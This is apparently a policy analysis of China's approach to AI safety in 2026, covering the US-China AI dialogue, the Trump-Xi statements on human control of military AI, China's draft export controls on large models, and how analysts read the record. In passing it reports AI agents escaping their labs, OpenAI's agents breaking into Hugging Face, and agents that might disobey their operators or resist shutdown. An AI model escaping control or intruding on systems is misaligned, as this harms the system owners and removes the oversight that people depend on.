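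A report could also reveal how capable a model is or which weakness let it escape. Triolo therefore expects the channel's survival to depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. Logogram proposes making the channel voluntary, with routine exchanges between emergencies so that both sides get used to it. This design would be easier for Beijing and Washington to accept, but either could stay silent about an embarrassing accident.

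Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the agreement's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel suspended in the same way would be unavailable during a political crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

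### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

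These two statements set different limits. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a small drone choosing its target, while a rule for "major" actions might allow that drone to attack on its own. Bessent's later description, that no major operation should start "without a human being involved", is closer to the rule for major actions. That wording could still allow software to make nearly all the decisions after a commander had approved the operation.

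China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described.

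| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions, November 2024 | In writing | In writing |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | In writing, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | In writing, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | In writing | In writing |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | Absent from the published summary |
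| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken, by Trump | Absent from the published summary |

Beijing's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. Its summary also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes, although Trump said he had discussed trade with Xi. But China did publish the 2024 nuclear understanding, so it can confirm an agreement on weapons when it wants to. Until it confirms this one, Chinese commanders have no public text to follow. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained the scope of the understanding or how anyone would monitor it.

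Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent. He warned that under wartime pressure, commanders may rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions belong to people. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its own use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

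On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. It found no details on what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

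### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to questions about American warnings by citing TC260's safety framework and supporting global AI governance, ETV Bharat reported. Its answer did not commit Chinese companies to a slower pace.

Opposition to a slowdown was clearer by December, when The Free Press Journal ran a report headlined "Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down". Two of the people it covered, Xue Lan and Gong Ke, are experts rather than national leaders, and both pointed out weaknesses in how companies control AI. Opposing a slowdown is compatible with wanting better tests and incident reports.

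Chinese state media often explain why they distrust Washington's intentions. On 12 November, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) criticized the United States for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, and called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Both comments concerned the American government's approach rather than Anthropic's proposal, but the same suspicion would apply to a joint slowdown that left American companies ahead.

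Because China is behind the United States, it also has a reason to keep going until it catches up. It would gain more if only American companies slowed down than if both countries did. Its reluctance to slow down is therefore weak evidence about how seriously it takes the danger, since it could be reluctant whether or not it was worried.

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". In an interview after the summit, he said both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. These statements are compatible if Trump accepts a small bilateral arrangement but opposes any worldwide one.

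Xi prefers rules made through the United Nations, which makes China sound much more willing than the United States to accept limits. But neither government has offered to slow its own companies, so their positions on the speed of development are closer than their speeches suggest.

### What the talks cost China

China has made officials available for talks, given a general promise on nuclear weapons and offered an incident channel that it has not yet used. Neither China nor the United States has offered inspections, access to unreleased models or limits on training, so China's caution is weak evidence of a distinctly Chinese position.

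Using the channel could provide better evidence of China's commitment to AI safety than agreeing in principle to have one, which carries almost no risk. If Beijing told Washington about a dangerous accident in a Chinese laboratory before foreigners discovered it, China would risk embarrassment and perhaps new restrictions. A government that only wanted to look responsible would be much less likely to disclose the accident.

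China's restraint over chips may have had a drawback, because it meant giving up a form of protest that Beijing had used before. In 2022 and 2024, Beijing broke off talks with Washington over Taiwan. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to advanced chips. A further restriction on China's chip access took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the remote access rules, but the meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power.

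China may have reasons other than concern about AI for holding the talks. A trade truce was due to last until 10 January 2027, and the governments had proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China benefits from the meetings regardless of what they achieve on AI.

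American officials have made trust harder to build. Treasury Secretary Bessent defended the lead of US laboratories by claiming that "any" AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The claim was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Chinese officials have less reason to report an accident to Bessent if he already blames Chinese models for every attack.

Trade negotiations probably helped restart the AI talks. The consultations between He Lifeng and Bessent gave both governments a forum for the AI talks, and three presidential meetings in one year created deadlines. No chip measure appears to have stopped a round of talks in 2026, although rivalry may have limited what officials could discuss. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that September's results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought cooperation was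 harder because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

Officials have also had an easier time with farm trade. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group held talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, called agriculture relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips. In AI talks, negotiators would first have to agree on what makes a model dangerous, which is harder to define than a quantity of soybeans or a tariff rate.

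The next AI meeting could cover what developers do before releasing a model. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that they discuss what developers must do before release. China could share its experience with compulsory filing and learn from American tests for cyber and biological risks, which its own filing tests largely lack.

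United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that China and the United States had set the meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

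## Growth policy and the export controls of 2026

China's government has set numerical targets for AI adoption but none for the safety of the most capable models. Its growth plans suggest that it puts competitiveness first. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 are harder to classify because they would restrict what Chinese companies can do with their best models abroad, and the commerce ministry defends them partly as a safety measure.

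### Targets and money

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan does not define penetration, so officials can choose a flattering measure, but they still have percentages and deadlines to report against.

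Safety is the last of eight supporting tasks in the plan, after models, data, computing power, applications, open source, talent and legislation. The State Council asks for protection against opaque models, invented answers and discrimination, but sets no numerical targets or deadlines. A specific safety target might require that, by 2027, every model above a certain size be tested for whether it can help people develop biological weapons.

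The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan call for full implementation of AI+ and a leading position in industrial uses of AI. They also call for better AI laws, policies and ethical standards, but again without a target. The Party was more forceful on chips, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs.

China's push for domestic chips also affects what companies may buy. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Trump said China later chose not to approve purchases of the more powerful H200. Both chips would have helped developers short of computing power, so Beijing seems willing to accept some delay in AI now to build a domestic chip industry. American policy strengthens the case for accepting that delay. The November 2026 limits on remote access to Nvidia chips set back China's efforts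 to build advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

The state has committed large sums to these goals. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI investment fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The chip fund is a partner in the AI fund, so the two sums overlap. Local governments also subsidise computing power, and no official total covers all of this support.

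| | Development | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | 70% penetration by 2027, 90% by 2030 | None known for testing frontier models |
| Deadline | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | An oversight system by 2029, with no measure of what would count as complete |
| State money | 344 billion yuan in the chip fund; about 60 billion in the AI fund | No published national figure |

The missing figure makes it impossible to calculate a ratio. Even with that figure, the ratio would be lopsided in any country, since a chip factory costs far more than a team of evaluators. Registered capital is also not the same as money spent. The lack of targets is better evidence of priorities, because a target for testing would be easy to write down.

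### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

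The entry on large models covers their "core technology", which includes weights, important checkpoints from training, source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest known Chinese training runs are at about a fifth of that.
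- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above this size: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking conditions as applying to models trained on "important data", roughly information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. Under this reading, a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages might need no licence. The law firms instead treat important data as a separate reason for control. Their reading is more likely right, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal set out exceptions for important data and warn that these do not exempt a model from the other conditions. One exception requires, among other things,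 that important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used.

The size condition affects Chinese developers much sooner than the computing condition because many of their large models are sparse, meaning only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The name of one Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. By this rule, it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 7 trillion. The size condition therefore covers models that the computing condition does not, although a developer could avoid it by staying just under 2 trillion parameters. Staying under that limit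 would become harder as models grow, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is the vaguest. The ministries name no ranking body, and ChinaTalk notes that the ranking measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A model could need an export licence because it came ninth in a safety ranking. The condition makes sense as a definition of technology that China would not want to lose, but little sense as a way to contain dangerous models.

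Other AI entries in the draft would ban exports of AI that creates and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would also require licences to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities, running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translating China's minority languages, among other things.

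Under a requirement that took effect immediately on 16 October, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. The requirement also covers exports they had already begun. Companies must judge for themselves whether the rules apply. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and suggests that the ministry wants better information before it decides what to license.

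### One model, several routes abroad

Suppose that Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters, no core or important data, and weights that it has not yet published. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the result depends on how the model reaches foreign users:

| Route | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an interface to servers in China | No | They receive answers but not the weights |
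| Moonshot runs it in its own data centre abroad | Yes, with an automatic licence possible | The weights leave China, but Moonshot keeps control of them |
| A foreign company hosts it on its servers | Yes, with a licence required | The weights go to a foreign company's computers |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | Yes at first release, with an automatic licence possible | Once public, the weights are outside the controls |

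The commerce ministry told reporters that providing access to a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or online software would not count as exporting it (reproduced in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Running a small version on a phone or laptop would not count either. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company may still be exporting technology if it also sends its customer unpublished source code.

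Hosting on a foreign company's servers is the strictest of the four. Moonshot could keep all its intellectual property and still need a licence, because the technology would have moved abroad. The ministry gave a company's "own cloud" overseas as an example of a lower-risk arrangement that could qualify for an automatic licence. It is unclear whether servers that Moonshot rents from Amazon but controls itself would also qualify. Zhipu already offers models through Amazon's cloud, so the answer has commercial consequences.

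The open-source exemption covers only technology that is already public, so it does not cover the first release of a new model. For that release, the ministry promised automatic licences and other easier procedures that would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Once Moonshot had published the weights, Amazon could host that version without a Chinese licence, but any unpublished training code would remain subject to export controls.

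Kimi K3 would be exempt from the rules because its weights are already public. So would DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the global top ten, according to the Chinese magazine South Reviews' *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The rules would apply to ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu has kept it closed. They would therefore give developers another reason to publish their weights, and ChinaTalk notes that developers also have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final.

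On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim system and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The speed supports the ministry's promise of easy procedures, but the report came from state media that wanted to calm the industry, and two cases do not show how officials would treat a model with dangerous capabilities.

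### Safety reasons and strategic reasons

The ministry gave two safety reasons for the AI entries. It wanted to stop non-state groups and other malicious users from obtaining tools for attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI "under human control". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also named a strategic reason, preventing "the outflow of core technologies". The provisions fit these reasons unequally:

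| Reason | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Ban on exporting malicious-code technology; licences for finding vulnerabilities | Easy procedures for open weights; limits on chip design |
| Human control | Perhaps some interest in capable agents | Freedom to build and run the same agents in China |
| Protecting Chinese data | Controls on models trained on core or important data | Limits based on size or ranking |
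| Keeping technology and companies Chinese | Controls on weights, code, chip designs and changes of ownership | Exemption for weights that are already public |
| Diplomatic influence | Easier exports to WAICO members | The detailed technical limits |

Preventing misuse is a convincing reason for the malicious-code ban. An even clearer safety measure is the ban, in the biomedical part of the draft, on exporting techniques that give disease-causing microbes new functions. But concern about misuse cannot explain why the draft treats open release more leniently than hosting by a foreign company, since open release is harder to police. If Zhipu built a new model good enough at finding vulnerabilities to fall under the draft, the company might still receive an automatic licence to publish it.

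For now, the exemption for published weights suggests that the Chinese ministry puts the spread of Chinese open models ahead of preventing misuse when the two conflict. It does not prove that the ministry's concern about misuse is insincere, since the rescinded American AI Diffusion rule also exempted published weights. According to Akin, the ministry has not released all the details of its easier procedures. Officials might therefore later refuse an automatic licence for an especially dangerous model.

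The argument that the export controls help keep AI under human control is weaker. According to South Reviews, an agent system can need an export licence if it meets accuracy requirements and can plan tasks of at least 20 steps, coordinate 60 agents or choose among 200 outside tools. These criteria measure how useful the system is, not whether it obeys its operator or accepts a shutdown, and keeping a disobedient agent in China does not make it safer.

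The desire to keep companies and technology Chinese explains more of the draft. The agent start-up Manus became famous in early 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks, and the NDRC's investment review office banned the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Registration is now compulsory when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk argues that this effectively turns the Manus decision into a general rule, so that a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving abroad.

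In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. The catalogue was thus already a tool for influencing technology sales to Americans before large language models became a safety issue. It has existed since 2001, so China would have had some technology controls without AI rivalry, but it is hard to imagine these AI entries without a rival wanting to buy or use the technology.

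In *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), Georgetown University's CSET interpreted China's addition of battery technology to the catalogue in 2025 as a sign that the country was confident of leading the world in it. That explanation does not work for the draft's limits on chip design, which cover processes of 14 nanometres and below, because China is behind on advanced chips. South Reviews suggests that the limits would stop foreign partners from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures. The rule would still allow exports of finished chips.

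Beijing may also want something to bargain with. South Reviews says the list gives China a bargaining chip and a bottom line in international talks on AI governance. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so. The ministry says the draft is routine and does not target any country. It also promised more support for technology exports that WAICO members need to build capacity and share technology. A poorer country could therefore gain easier access to Chinese technology by joining WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, which is useful to Beijing regardless of how dangerous the model is.

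These motives do not all favour growth. Chinese companies could lose foreign customers and buyers because of the licence requirements, which The Straits Times warns may hamper development. The government seems prepared to accept some loss to individual companies to keep important technology under national control. This fits a policy of putting competitiveness first only if competitiveness means the country's position rather than the profits of Moonshot or Baidu.

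### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, but the rules were not final by early December. The law firm Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the ministries would determine the final scope after the comment period. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposed amendments. No final catalogue or revised draft is known from those weeks.

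The consultation has therefore had no visible effect on the thresholds or exemptions. Companies still have to register, and the licence requirements and bans remain proposals. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published two days after the deadline, defended the existing text and repeated that most AI technology would remain free to export. A delay of a few weeks is little evidence of whether the ministries will change their minds, since the CAC's AI rules took between four months and a year to go from draft to taking effect.

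The commerce ministry went further on robots on 30 November, when it announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots with military or dual uses would require licences from 29 December. The Straits Times called this a tit-for-tat move, because Washington had restricted some foreign-made robots in July. The measure is separate from the October draft, but it makes it harder to explain the draft as purely routine.

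### Why a limit on exports is not a limit on building

If the ministries adopted every AI entry, a Chinese developer could still train a model with 10 trillion parameters, use it internally, sell foreigners access through an interface and, subject to the CAC's filing rules, offer it to the Chinese public. The thresholds would determine when the developer needs permission to send the technology abroad. They would not require a safety test, a pause in training or stronger protection against an agent that escapes.

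California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers above the threshold must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents, wherever their users are. The Chinese draft would apply only when technology or its ownership crosses a border, so it would not cover an incident in which an AI agent escaped a laboratory and caused harm within China.

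Export controls can keep a malicious-code system away from foreign criminals, and registration lets officials know who is receiving a powerful model. But the controls cannot make that model safer for people in China or stop its developer from building a more dangerous one. To use the new thresholds for safety at home, the government could require weapons tests and incident reports for every model above 2 trillion parameters. The AI law that officials promised to speed up in November would be an obvious place for these requirements.

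## How analysts interpret the record

Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, says China has the strictest AI rules in the world. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Beijing recognises the dangers but has put rapid development first. Both judgements appear in Ibarra Abogados Rimon Law's *¿Va China Realmente Adelante En Regular La IA?* (2026), which summarises The Economist's article on whether China values speed over safety.

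Schaefer's and SemiAnalysis's views are more compatible than they seem because they concern different rules. Schaefer's claim fits the rules on public chatbots, while SemiAnalysis looks for duties on the most capable models, which the European Union and California impose and China does not. *Nathan Goes to China*, a visitor's account from The Cognitive Revolution, explains the gap by noting that American safety researchers ask what anyone could do with an open-weight model, while Chinese regulation applies to the service. China can therefore regulate a chatbot strictly while being lenient with the model behind it.

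Other analysts ask what the rules and warnings are for. *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) describes the Chinese system as "censorship by design". *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the country's policymakers worry more about political and social disorder than about human extinction.

| Analyst | Judgement | Main basis |
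|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Singer | Concern about extreme risks is growing, but development still comes first | Close reading of TC260's framework |
| MIRI | China is willing to coordinate on AI | Public statements and agreements |
| Concordia AI | Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but rank them differently | Research papers, policy documents, contacts in the field |
| Schaefer | China takes AI risk seriously but denies that its own progress is the problem | Daily monitoring of Chinese policy |
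| SemiAnalysis | Beijing puts fast development first | Count of published tests; comparison of legal duties |
| Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama | The rules build in censorship | Legal comparison of six countries |
| Chan | Political and social risks worry Beijing most | Interpretation of policy and industry debate |

### How far the evidence goes

Sheehan has held much the same view for two years. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing "may be giving real weight" to talk that had been mostly symbolic, but judged that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Singer, Elmgren and Guest reached a similar conclusion after interviewing people about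 CnAISDA. Their AI Frontiers article calls frontier safety "a secondary priority" and names company compliance with the pledges as a key test.

MIRI is more hopeful, but its April 2026 memo is three pages of favourable quotations and events with no counter-evidence. Only one of its 11 entries, on the Third Plenum, is about a domestic policy document. Most of the others come from settings with a foreign audience, such as Davos and the UN Security Council, where China's ambassador said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". The memo shows that Chinese officials have said such things for years, but not how often they said the opposite or what they did afterwards.

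Collections of statements about risk provide little evidence of how common such statements are, even when the collections cover both countries. For example, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) gathered remarks by leaders and experts and found concern about extreme risk on each side.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of shared priorities, because Chinese policy writers may borrow a foreign concept without giving it the same priority. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that they follow foreign safety research closely, down to working papers on jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison that found Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them.

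Counts depend on what the analyst counts, even though they look more objective. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 3.6 percent of Chinese model releases. Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies had reported results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Both can be right, because a company that publishes one result for one of its hundred models counts fully in Concordia AI's figure but hardly at all in SemiAnalysis's. Neither figure measures the quality of the tests.

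Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama compared how well six countries protect free expression in AI, and ranked the United States first and China last. Their evidence on censorship is strong, but they do not claim to measure frontier risk. A country could rank first without testing whether any of its models help with weapons. They also criticise the EU's duties on systemic risk as too vague, so they may be counting some safety regulation against a country.

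### Chinese scientists on the danger

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows that there is a conversation about AI risk in China. It takes place mostly in Chinese and often in speeches to purely Chinese audiences, so it is unlikely to be a campaign to fool foreigners. This evidence contradicts the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who told Congress in June 2025 he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China.

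Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that could improve themselves and surpass the human brain. He was hopeful, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred better defences to slower progress, comparing this to building a stronger shield rather than blunting a spear. His academy has produced little safety research.

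Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. The Cognitive Revolution finds China visibly below that line, with safety lagging capability, and reports that Chinese researchers don't much dispute this. Zhou's view carries more weight than Huang's because his laboratory does some of the country's best work on dangerous capabilities.

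Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about unreliable neural networks, not an AI takeover. He also has a commercial interest in alarm about AI, as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security.

Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party, but Logogram argues that they have considerable freedom when the leadership has no settled view. Their statements are therefore better evidence of their views than their omissions. For example, a scientist who never calls for a pause in Chinese AI development may oppose one, or may just be avoiding conflict with the Party.

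Industry leaders can draw a different lesson from the same risks. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, which sells AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that Americans debate. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

### What surveys add

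The Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Students at elite Chinese universities gave similar answers in a separate survey and ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity, yet 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Chinese and German views of AI on a scale from −100 to 100 percent. In the Chinese sample, misuse by criminals scored 100 because everyone who rated it chose the maximum, while AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40. The unanimous answer and scores such as 33.3 suggest that few people rated each item, so the ranking may not hold for China as a whole.

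These surveys predate Mythos and the agent escapes of 2026, and none of them asked officials how much growth they would give up for safety. Evidence of what Chinese experts think comes mostly from their own writing and the impressions of people who know them. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, for example, was drawing on experience rather than a poll when he told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks".

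### The case for each reading

Risk concern rests on these steps:

1. Chinese scientists warned at home about AI beyond human control years before the subject brought diplomatic rewards.
2. State bodies later took up the warnings. A report for a forum that the CAC organises mentioned risks to "even human survival", as Concordia AI notes.
3. Officials who cared only about censorship, growth or prestige would have had little reason to do this.
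4. So some officials worry about the risk itself.

The third step is the weakest. A committee that writes standards on loss of control gains work and influence whether or not its members believe in the danger. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers seem to consider runaway self-improvement a long way off. A defender can answer that officials have gone beyond committee papers on cyber risks. NDTV reports that after Mythos they drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to prevent the use of their models for malicious code. Because that duty would burden companies, it is decent evidence that officials are concerned about AI-assisted attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of concern about AI that escapes its operators.

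The argument for international leadership starts from American policy:

1. Washington has withdrawn from much of the diplomacy on AI safety.
2. China has filled the gap with conferences, plans and WAICO.
3. These bring influence abroad without limiting Chinese developers.
4. So influence is the main aim.

*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature on the Shanghai conference, supports the second step by describing China as seemingly the "default steward" of the technology. But Xi announced his Initiative in 2023, while Washington was still active, so it was not filling a gap left by American withdrawal. One could reply that the withdrawal made an existing policy more rewarding, which is plausible for WAICO. Even so, the argument explains China's diplomacy much better than its domestic standards.

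For domestic control, the case is about what the law leaves out:

1. Control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, as Sheehan and Singer found.
2. No Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons.
3. A government that feared catastrophe most would have closed that gap early.
4. So the binding rules mainly protect the Party.

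CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* agrees, calling enforcement lax and arguing that the state steps in when a company or product challenges Party control. The CAC could easily have extended its filing tests to cover the weapons risk after TC260 named it in February 2024. One can object that regulators everywhere begin with harms they have already seen, and that no chatbot has yet caused an epidemic, but this objection was stronger before TC260 identified the risk.

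Finally, the case for competitiveness first:

1. Beijing loosens its grip on AI when it worries about growth or about falling behind.
2. It leaves precautions voluntary where they could delay a frontier model.
3. It is not known to have held back a leading Chinese model on safety grounds.
4. So safety gives way when it conflicts with catching up.

Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that China's AI rules offer the public "little protective value" and help the industry by giving it information and coordination. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Beijing talks about AI mainly in terms of its economic and industrial uses. The Carnegie Endowment describes minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, even though the economy was growing steadily at about 6.5 percent a year, so worry about technology may influence regulation more than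 worry about growth.

A more serious objection to the third step is that no Chinese model may have been dangerous enough to stop. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three possible outcomes for the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos: open release, staged access beginning with ministries, or secrecy inside laboratories and government. The release of GLM-5.3 a month later was close to open release, which weakens the objection, at least for cyber risks. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could still change Beijing's policy on open weights. But she told the Trivium China Podcast that, judging by its response to COVID-19, China would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

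### Two inferences that fail

A rule can serve both censorship and safety, although some critics infer from the rules' role in censorship that they do not serve safety. The CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI would have required chatbots to reflect "Socialist Core Values", but the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that it also included privacy protection, transparency and ways for people to seek redress.

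The China Media Project easily jailbroke regulated chatbots, which suggests that strict censorship does not necessarily make a model safe in other ways. ChinaTalk found sellers on the shopping site Taobao offering tests that match the CAC's requirements, so a small company may be able to buy part of the filing process as a service. A better, narrower criticism is that the required tests leave out weapons.

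Chinese leaders' repeated statements that AI must stay under human control don't show that they are sincere, because an insincere leader could just as easily say the same. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Premier Li Qiang's speeches won't persuade American leaders while all of China's frontier companies have worse safety practices than xAI, but that a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53 might. The Future of Life Institute graded Zhipu and Alibaba slightly above xAI in 2026, so the comparison no longer holds for every company, though the argument about the law still holds.

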